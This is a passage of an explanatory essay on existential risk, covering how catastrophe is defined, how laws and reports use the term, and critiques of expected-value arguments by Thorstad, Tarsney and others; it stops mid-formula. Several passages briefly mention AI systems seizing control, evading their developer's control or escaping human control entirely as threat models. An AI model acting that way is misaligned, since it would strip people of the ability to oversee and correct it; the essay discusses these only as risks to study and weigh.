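A definition based on expected value also has to distinguish events that cause damage from events that only reveal it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people still hope to overthrow, although its rulers have secretly used AI to make their power permanent. When the public finds out, its estimate of the future's value falls sharply. If we simply updated our probabilities on the news, the discovery would count as the catastrophe. Greaves instead considers what the discovery causes. It doesn't make the regime more permanent, so the takeover was the catastrophe.

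These differences can affect priorities. Suppose the nuclear war has a 2 per cent chance of happening. On Bostrom's wording, it poses an existential risk of 1.8 per cent, because one collapse in ten ends in recovery. With Greaves's 50 per cent threshold, the risk is the full 2 per cent. Suppose also that seed banks and buried libraries would raise the chance of recovery to 40 per cent. Bostrom's figure drops to 1.2 per cent, but Greaves's stays at 2 per cent because the war would still destroy 60 per cent of expected value. Under either definition, the expected loss from the war falls by a third, yet anyone who looked only at Greaves's figure would think the libraries were useless. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a forum post, complains more generally that the field's vocabulary draws people away from expected-value analysis, and the complaint is fair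 here.

### What "potential" and "drastic" leave open

Humanity's "potential" could mean the best future that is still possible. The war would not reduce potential in this sense, since the survivors might rebuild everything, even if their chance of doing so were one in a million. Greaves rejects this reading because almost nothing short of extinction would then count as an existential catastrophe, and perhaps not even extinction would, if some freak physical event could bring humanity back.

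Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible. If wise choices would raise the survivors' chance of rebuilding to 60 per cent, the war would reduce their potential only from 100 to 60. But a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe largely because we don't expect its rulers to act wisely, and this reading assumes that they will. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, which makes the two kinds of definition equivalent. Ord deliberately left the question open.

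I would not treat the two as interchangeable in Bostrom's paper, though.

Suppose the best future we could reach is worth 1,000, but we realistically expect 100, and some event locks in a future worth 90. That loses only 10 per cent of expected value, but it rules out 91 per cent of what was possible. This would be one of Bostrom's flawed realisations, but not a catastrophe under the 2015 definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted that, on Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord sides with Bostrom. He compares locking in the present state of civilisation to parents choosing not to educate their child, who may not suffer at the time but loses most of what life could have offered.

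It is unclear how much of humanity's potential must be lost for the loss to be "drastic". Ord writes that the greater part must be gone and that very little remains. A loss of 60 per cent meets the first condition but hardly the second. Convergence Analysis would require the loss of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, which rules out 60 per cent but leaves it unclear whether 85 per cent would count.

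Bostrom's other condition, permanence, excludes some horrors that are as bad as extinction. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, and then life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as if humanity had died out, but the damage doesn't last. Greaves still sees a case for adding the condition, because the dangers people actually worry about would all make the whole future worse.

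### Catastrophes without a single event

Most of these definitions fit a war or a coup better than a slow decline. Ord allows for delay by dating a catastrophe to the point of no return, so emissions this century could be an existential catastrophe even if their worst effects came much later. Maheshwari's review of *The Precipice*, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, notes that a pandemic too weak to end humanity's future by itself might still contribute to a permanent collapse if we had also failed to deal with other risks.

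The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this idea for artificial intelligence in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk involves an abrupt disaster, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

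Any definition that requires a single event has trouble with accumulated losses. If 100 setbacks each destroy 2 per cent of the remaining expected value, together they destroy about 87 per cent, but none is close to a catastrophe on its own. One of the definitions Greaves considers can handle this because it compares the objective chances at two times, regardless of which event made the difference. By that definition, these setbacks amount to an existential catastrophe over a century, even though little changes in any one year.

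Kasirzadeh's distinction shows that a society could collapse through accumulated setbacks, but not that this is likely. Societies also repair damage, and one that recovered from each setback before the next would not collapse this way. But someone who looks only for decisive risks, such as an AI takeover, could miss the danger. Preventing a takeover requires control of the most capable AI systems, while preventing accumulated damage also requires stronger institutions and limits on many ordinary uses of AI.

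### How governments use the term

Lawmakers have mostly chosen simpler definitions. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The act used "global catastrophic risk" for events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess both kinds of risk over the next 30 years, including those from pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies.

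Officials can apply this definition without deciding what makes a future desirable. But it puts a permanent world tyranny in the same class as a disaster from which everyone recovers within a generation. The nuclear war in the example wouldn't be existential under the act even if the survivors never rebuilt anything. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had recommended saying "extinction risk" when people mean that, because everyone understands it. Congress instead defined "existential risk" as the risk of extinction, which left no separate name for permanent failure without extinction.

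The United Nations has used the term more loosely. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), the Secretary-General called for an effort to better define the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks facing the world. In the Pact for the Future (2024), member states warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" without defining either.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known public statement on AI risk, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The phrase "global priority" also appears in the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, but the statement does not use the word "existential" and mentions only extinction, the first of his four classes of existential risk.

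Some later laws use a much lower threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". This includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, if it arises in one of several specified ways, such as a model evading its developer's control. In 2008, Bostrom and Ćirković gave ten million deaths as a clear case of global catastrophe, which is 200,000 times the law's figure of 50. A low threshold makes sense in a law that companies have to follow and courts have to apply, but a developer could comply with this law without considering whether a disaster would be permanent.

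The *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international panel of experts with the backing of some 30 governments, comes closer to Bostrom's idea. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, the experts described "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They noted that some experts thought the outcome could be as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The 2026 edition kept the basic description. Marginalisation is a permanent loss that people could survive, and the American definition leaves out such losses. However, "no clear path" is less strict than "permanent" and could describe survivors with a 10 per cent chance of recovery.

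## Do the expected-value calculations hold?

Bostrom's calculations multiply a small reduction in existential risk by the value of an enormous future. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument, but disputes the value assigned to that future. He argues that people who survive one danger still have to survive the next, so if the dangers keep coming, the future that a safety programme saves will probably be short.

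### When the danger never goes away

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model that Ord had used. Every century humanity survives is worth *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

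*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth only five centuries if the risk is one in six, but 999 centuries if it is one in 1,000.

Now suppose a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survivors gain this century, worth *v*, and the future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The programme is therefore worth

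*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

A 10 per cent cut in the risk produces the same gain whether the risk is high or low. With a risk of one in six, the cut raises the chance of survival by one in 60, and survivors can expect six centuries' worth of value, so the gain is a tenth of a century's worth. With a risk of 2 per cent, the cut raises the chance of survival by only one in 500, but survivors can expect 50 centuries' worth of value, so the gain is again a tenth of a century's worth.

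Even removing this century's risk altogether would be worth just one century. That is still a lot, since billions of people live in a century. But a cut of one trillionth is worth only a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Pessimism about risk lowers a programme's value even more when the programme reduces risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one percentage point this century is worth about six years of civilisation if the risk is one in six, and 50 years if it is 2 per cent. In 2003 Bostrom judged one percentage point to be worth a delay of 10 million years, because he treated existential risk as a single obstacle after which the future would be secure. In Thorstad's model, a risk of one in six per century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.18 per cent a year, even though the model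 gives future wellbeing as much weight as ours.

Thorstad considers whether a growing civilisation would rescue the argument. Suppose the nth century from now is worth n² times as much as this one. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 49,950 if it is 0.2 per cent. Growth adds far more to the value of the cut when risk is low, because most of the value comes late and a high-risk civilisation probably won't survive that long.

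Exponential growth could overcome any constant risk. If the risk were one in six per century, growth of just 20 per cent per century, continued for ever, would make the expected value infinite. Thorstad finds such endless growth implausible. If today's income per person grew at 2.1 per cent a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

Reducing risk in every century at once does not help much either. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it permanently by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Someone who thinks the risk is high can conclude that reducing it is astronomically valuable only if they also assume the danger is temporary.

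### The time of perils

The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the coming period. The phrase comes from Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations discover technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and that only some learn to set limits and survive.

Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every century after that. A safe future is then worth about 10,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of survival by one in 60, but the gain is now about 167 centuries instead of a tenth of a century.

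More generally, let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, and let *S* be the value of the safe future that follows. The programme is worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*.

The first part can never exceed *fv*, so nearly all the value of a very good programme comes from the second. That second part shrinks as the dangerous period gets longer, because humanity becomes less likely to reach safety whatever this generation does. The table shows the formula's results, in centuries' worth of value, for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, starting from one in six.

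| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.7 | 17 | 167 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.1 | 80 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 3.3 | 32 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. The other has to survive a year, which is practically impossible, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

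Sagan and Ord hope that the danger will pass as humanity becomes wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk by enough. The risk has to fall from one in six to one in 10,000, a factor of more than 1,600. A united world would care about everyone's survival instead of one nation's. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so unity would give their governments at most 20 times as many people to protect.

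This reply isn't decisive. A government that cares 20 times as much about a danger might reduce it by more or less than a factor of 20, and several virtues together could achieve more than any one of them. Thorstad accepts that a combination might be enough, but he is right that nobody has shown it would be.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a larger share of their income on safety. In his model, risk rises with consumption, *C*, and falls with the output of the safety sector, *H*:

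risk = *δC*^*ε* / *H*^*β*,

where *δ*, *ε* and *β* are constants. If safety output grows fast enough relative to consumption, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner proves that the best possible spending would achieve this under a range of conditions, leaving a real chance that humanity survives for billions of years.

Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main doubts. First, the dangers that most worry pessimists come from new technology, not from consumption, and safety research can itself create dangerous technologies. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Second, the model describes what an ideal society would spend, but real governments have good reason to let others pay, as Bostrom pointed out in 2002.

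Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets at once. But Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century. A colony on Mars might not escape a hostile superintelligence or an engineered virus that people carry there. Colonies many light years apart would have more warning, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years, and the table shows how much would be lost by waiting that long.

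Thorstad sets aside one further argument, that advanced artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single agency able to manage the risks. This is a large omission, because many pessimists think AI is the main danger. A superintelligence that turned out well might also make later disasters much less likely within decades, as in the top row of the table. But such an agency, a singleton, could itself cause a permanent catastrophe.

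There is little historical evidence either way. People a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that now seem greatest, so removing today's dangers would not guarantee a safe future. Bostrom expects that a technologically mature civilisation would have few dangerous inventions left to make. If he is right, the danger will eventually end, though perhaps not for many centuries.

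### How high is the risk now?

Since 2020 the estimates have ranged from about 1 per cent to one in six, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Outcome | Method | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | One author's judgement | 1 in 6 |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | Median of experts | 6 per cent |
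| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | Median of proven forecasters | 1 per cent |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, from AI alone | Median of 2,778 researchers, not all asked the same question | 5 or 10 per cent, depending on wording |

Ord reached his total by judging each danger separately. He put the risk at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. His total also includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, which the tournament's question about extinction did not cover.

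The tournament's participants had four months to discuss the questions, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's mind much. They disagreed most about AI, for which the experts' median estimate was 3 per cent and the forecasters' 0.38 per cent. Nobody knows how well the forecasters' skill at short-range prediction carries over to unprecedented events decades away. The experts know more about the dangers, though people who think a danger is serious are also more likely to make a career of studying it.

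Answers to the researchers' survey were sensitive to wording. The median was 10 per cent when the question named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, but 5 per cent when it asked about AI advances in general, even though that covers more ways for things to go wrong. All of these estimates predate the rapid advances in AI of 2025 and 2026.

A higher estimate of risk does not necessarily strengthen the case for safety. If risk stays constant, a 10 per cent cut is worth a tenth of a century on any of these figures. If risk will drop to one in 10,000 after this century, the same cut is worth about 10 centuries when the present risk is 1 per cent, 60 when it is 6 per cent and 167 when it is one in six. If the danger lasts *N* centuries, the value of reaching safety is greatest when the risk per century is 1/*N*. Someone who puts the risk per century at one in six and then becomes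 slightly more pessimistic should therefore care more about safety if the danger will last less than six centuries, and less if it will last longer. Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case is true only if the danger lasts long enough.

### Later dangers, other dangers and fewer people

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published calculations. He begins with Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by 10⁻⁸ would save an expected 100 million of the 10¹⁶ future lives possible on Earth. That figure is right only if survivors last the full billion years that Bostrom assumed.

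The figure of 10⁻⁸ must therefore refer to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in those billion years. If the risk *r* is the same in each of the ten million centuries, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For this to reach even 10⁻⁸, the risk per century has to be below about 1.8 in a million, which is roughly 90,000 times lower than one in six. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, but his equation gives 1.8.)

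A reduction that sounds tiny may therefore require enormous progress sustained for millions of years. Suppose instead that this generation cuts its own risk by 10⁻⁸ and the risk remains one in six in every later century. If humanity survives this generation, it can expect to last six more centuries. With Bostrom's billion people alive at a time, each living for a century, the expected gain is about 60 lives instead of 100 million.

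This also makes safety a problem of cooperation between generations. If one generation takes a one-in-ten risk of extinction, and humanity wants an average risk of one in a million per century, the next 100,000 centuries would have to be completely safe to make up for it. Each generation bears only a small part of the harm of extinction, and no generation can punish a later one for being careless.

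Thorstad's second complaint is that calculations about one danger often leave out all the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that such a catastrophe would destroy 10¹⁶ years of life, or ten billion people living for a million years. If the biological risk is 2 per cent per century, the programme costs 12.5 cents for each year of life it saves.

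But a risk of 2 per cent per century would by itself end humanity after about 50 centuries on average, so it makes little sense to assume 10,000 centuries. When Thorstad adds other dangers that bring the total risk to 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life. If the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250, which he compares with about $100 for the best global health charities. On one of the lower estimates of biological risk, the same corrections raise the cost from $18 to about $36,000.

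He also argues that writers confuse the number of people a place could support with the number who will live there. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries the figure is well below two. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world average settled at 1.66, the population would peak and then shrink, and only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Bostrom's smallest estimate is over 300,000 times larger.

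Some groups still have large families, and new technology might make it easier to raise children. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling even in those groups, that children often don't share their parents' preferences, and that washing machines and disposable nappies haven't stopped the decline. These are good reasons not to assume the planet will be full. But projecting one birth rate over thousands of years is speculative too, and he warns readers not to place too much confidence in it.

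Extinction would still matter with the smaller population. If 30 billion people will otherwise be born, preventing a one-percentage-point risk of immediate extinction saves 300 million of those lives in expectation. But with the smaller population, raising the birth rate could matter as much as reducing existential risk. Digital minds would change the calculation again, since their makers could design them to value expansion.

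Thorstad's three "mistakes" are disagreements about the facts. Someone who expects risk to fall and humanity to spread has multiplied the numbers correctly, but using assumptions that may not be visible in the finished calculation. Thorstad adds that if writers missed three important factors, they have probably missed others. Some of those could raise the value of safety.

### How much confidence in safety is enough?

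Supporters of Bostrom's argument don't have to be sure that the time of perils is real. In December 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that a vast future loses its importance in the calculation only if the chance of bringing existential risk close to zero is itself close to zero, an extremely confident assumption that is hard to justify. The blogger also argues that even if safety work mattered 100 times less than its supporters had thought, it would still do far more good in expectation than work with short-term benefits.

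The 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk saves about 60 lives if the danger never falls. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the survivors go on to live through the full billion years, that possibility alone is worth 10⁻⁸ × 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = one million lives. The value of safety falls as far as Thorstad suggests only if one is certain, or almost certain, that lasting safety is impossible.

But the kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose we aren't sure whether the risk per century is one in six or one in 10,000, but we know it will stay the same for ever. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is worth a tenth of a century in either case, so it is worth the same when we don't know which is true. The gain is large only if there is some chance that the risk is high now and will be much lower later.

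A sceptic can also object that a hypothesis doesn't deserve a 1 per cent chance just because nobody has disproved it. Someone could give the same probability to the idea that survival will lead to an equally vast and terrible future, and the two possibilities might cancel out. The time of perils hypothesis has better support than an arbitrary possibility, because societies do sometimes control the dangers they create, but arithmetic can't determine how probable it is.

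### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney centres the calculation on uncertainty. He asks whether the future's importance grows faster than our ability to influence it shrinks as we look further ahead. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years.

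To estimate the effect of that spending, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. The work would take about 10¹⁶ hours. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate very pessimistic, since the first hours of work should achieve more than the average hour.

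The benefit lasts until a later event makes it irrelevant. Humanity might die out anyway, or another civilisation might have taken its place if it had died out earlier. Tarsney calls the yearly rate of such events *r* and starts counting a thousand years from now, so his model can allow for a time of perils before then.

If humanity stays on Earth, each year of civilisation provides about six billion years of healthy life. Multiplying by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives an expected gain of 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year that civilisation continues. Civilisation would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the 10,000 years of healthy life from public health. This requires *r* below about 1.2 in 100 million per year, which Tarsney regards as extremely demanding.

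Space settlement makes the requirement much easier to meet. In his other model, people spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, and each star supports 300 million people. Under these assumptions, safety spending does more good than public health if *r* is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3 per cent per century. Over part of the range, dividing *r* by ten makes the spending about 10,000 times more valuable, because civilisation lasts longer and reaches many more stars.

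Thorstad objects that settlers wouldn't move on as soon as they arrived. If each colony takes a thousand years to grow before sending ships to a star five light years away, people spread 20 times more slowly. The required risk then falls to about 0.15 per cent per century. This correction is reasonable, and it shows how much the result depends on guesses about how future people will behave.

Tarsney concludes that the comparison should not rest on any single guess. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that humanity settles space and, if it does, one chance in 1,000 that *r* is no more than one in a million per year. Those odds make safety spending at least 47 times as good as public health spending in expectation. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers build computers around stars to run happy minds raises the ratio to more than 100 billion.

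A reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of such computers, or of ships travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls this overconfident but admits that he can't prove this from the evidence. He also acknowledges that the $1 million has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of saving humanity, and that most of the benefit comes in futures that are themselves very unlikely. On some reasonable views, the case for safety depends on a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

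The gamble is much less extreme under other reasonable assumptions. If $1 million can raise the chance of survival by one in ten million, and a stable, spacefaring future is more likely than not, someone would have to ignore probabilities of around one in 100 million to prefer spending the money on public health. Tarsney thinks longtermism survives the challenge, but possibly on a scale of thousands or millions of years instead of billions or trillions. If *r* is one in 100,000 per year, nearly all the expected benefit comes within the next one or two million years.

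### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom himself illustrated how badly tiny probabilities can mislead. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to have magical powers. He offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will do it, so the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up his wallet.

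The problem arises even without claims of magic. In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future. Almost any action has some minute chance of affecting human survival, so anyone with a good enough story could ask for almost anything.

At first, Pascal becomes more doubtful as the promised reward grows. He thinks the mugger might repay 100 livres but almost certainly wouldn't repay 20,000. This justifies keeping his wallet only if the probability he assigns to being repaid falls at least as fast as the reward rises. It is easy to say that a promise of ten times as much is less believable, but much harder to show that it is always at least ten times less believable.

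Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest that Pascal should consider many other possible muggers. One who is equally unlikely might reward him for keeping his wallet, so he has no reason to favour the one in front of him. This reply works well against a stranger's unsupported promise, but less well against the case for research on a known danger, where there is evidence that the work reduces the risk. But when the supposed effect is as small as 10⁻²⁰, as in one of Bostrom's examples from 2013, it is hard to know whether an action raises or lowers the risk.

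### The defence of fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that a chance, however tiny, of a good enough outcome is better than a certain, modest benefit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates it with a choice between two charities. Given $2,000, one will certainly save a person from dying of malaria. The other will study whether future computers made from an exotic form of matter could support blissful minds for ever. Expected value favours the second charity even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, though choosing it almost certainly means that the person with malaria dies and nothing is gained.

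Most people reject this conclusion at once. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million.

Rejecting fanaticism also has a drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1 per cent. Every trade looks good, but after 693 of them the chance is about a half. After 50,000 it is less than one in 10²¹, so the person dies that night.

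Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must accept one of three unwelcome conclusions. A reckless theory takes every trade. A timid theory at some point refuses an improvement, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Putting an upper limit on value is a natural way to be timid, but then distant events can affect what we should do today. Suppose the total value of history can't exceed 1,000 units, and we can either add 10 units for certain or take a 2 per cent chance of adding 900. If the past contributed nothing, the gamble has an expected value of 18 units and we should take it. If the ancient Egyptians and everyone else before us contributed 600, the gamble can add no more than 400, so its expected value is only 8 and we should take the certain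 10. It seems absurd that a charity's choice of project should depend on how much value there was in ancient Egypt.

Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but this can prevent people from achieving something worthwhile together. If ten million donors could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they would reduce it by one percentage point. But if each donor ignored probabilities below one in a million, none of them would give anything.

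Reckless theories also have absurd implications. According to Beckstead and Thomas, they value any chance of an infinite reward above every finite one. A supporter of existential risk reduction who accepted such a theory would have to rank preventing a pandemic below any project with a slightly better chance of producing infinite bliss. Fully accepting fanaticism could therefore lead away from Bostrom's priorities as easily as towards them.

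The arguments for fanaticism are also disputed. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines the argument from remote events and a related one by Wilkinson. He finds that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. Narrower versions of these principles can support it, but all the consistent positions that remain are uncomfortable.

The blog post *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that someone who gives fanaticism only a one in ten billion chance of being true should still act like a fanatic, because so much is at stake if it is true. But this argument uses expected value to decide between moral theories, and people who reject fanaticism have reason to reject that method too.

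How much this matters for existential risk depends on who is deciding. A government programme that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 16 to 15 per cent is no more fanatical than a vaccination campaign. One donor's share of that programme may have only a tiny chance of making the difference, but so does one vote in a national election. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that a rule strict enough to exclude the usual longtermist projects will probably also exclude voting, wearing a seatbelt and building safer nuclear reactors. He adds that it would be naive to put existential risk ahead of everything else when the chance of preventing extinction is one in a quadrillion. The reduction in risk in Bostrom's example, 10⁻²⁰, is 100,000 times smaller than that.

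## Speed or safety when only some lives count

The calculations that favour safety over speed depend on counting people who may never exist. Such people don't count on a person-affecting view, which Bostrom considers in the last part of *Astronomical Waste*.

Bostrom first supposed that nobody now alive will live long enough to use much of the wealth of other star systems. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years in total. He called this a large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. On this assumption, reducing existential risk would be very important but not automatically the top priority, and donors would have to work out in detail where they could do the most good.

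The answer changes if some people alive today might reach that future, perhaps because medicine learns to stop ageing. Technological forecasts have a poor record, so Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. More money does little for people who already have enough, but advanced technology might turn resources into sharper minds and far longer lives, and the value of these might not diminish. If success meant a billion years of good life, a 1 per cent chance of it would be worth ten million years, compared with the 40 years a person would otherwise lose to extinction.

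On a person-affecting view, speed matters as well as safety, since a cure for ageing that arrives in 200 years saves nobody now alive. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, whereas a total utilitarian should still choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. About 62 million people die every year. If a new technology would prevent nearly all these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75 per cent risk of extinction. Reducing that risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to about 16 months, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years for total utilitarians.

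### What safety is worth to people alive today

Gregory Lewis, who also wrote about the horsepox experiment, estimated the cost of saving years of life by reducing extinction risk, assuming nobody lives longer than usual. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) started from a world of 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Extinction would take an average of 32.5 years from each person, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and supposed that $1 billion a year could reduce that risk by a hundredth.

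Multiplying these figures gives about 247,000 years of life for each $1 billion, or roughly $4,000 per year of life. Lewis also allowed for uncertainty about the inputs, which gave an average of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000. These costs are far higher than the $100 or so that Thorstad estimated for the best global health charities, but Lewis thinks they compare well with extra health spending in rich countries.

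The least certain input is how much risk the money would remove, which Lewis took from Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Thorstad's main objection to their calculation is that later dangers would cut the future short. This hardly affects Lewis's calculation, because people alive today have only a few decades to lose. For them, a 10 per cent cut in risk is worth more when the risk is high, whereas in Thorstad's simplest model it is worth the same at any level of risk. With Ord's risk estimate of one in six instead of 1 per cent, Lewis's average cost would fall to about $550 per year of life.

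Person-affecting views also differ over who counts. If only people alive today matter, preventing a catastrophe in 2100 is worth little, since most of them will be dead by then. Other versions include everyone who will exist whatever we do. On those versions, planting a bomb with a 1,000-year timer would still be wrong, because it would kill people.

Governments could reach a similar conclusion through standard cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that it already justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Suppose a country of 300 million people will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. It should then pay up to $30 billion to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills all its citizens by one in 100,000.

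Shulman and Thornley think the best-known longtermist argument would be a bad guide for a democracy because it "overshoots" and would have governments impose extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. Longtermists can appeal to other considerations, such as what we owe to past generations, but a finance ministry can't use these to work out how much to spend. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend more than cost-benefit analysis justifies, by whatever amount their citizens are willing to pay for altruistic reasons. Governments would still need an estimate of how much each programme would reduce risk, and for many dangers nobody has a good one.

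### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. The possibility of much longer lives is central to the paper. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation on a patient with heart disease, because everyone alive will otherwise die within decades and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure ageing.

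*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts a different moral standpoint from Bostrom's 2003 argument but does not retract that argument. Bostrom cites it as an example of the impersonal approach, which counts possible future people, and leaves a new impersonal analysis for later. In the forum discussion of the paper, he said that he would not endorse its person-affecting standpoint all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view.

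His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for ever, about 0.07 per cent a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

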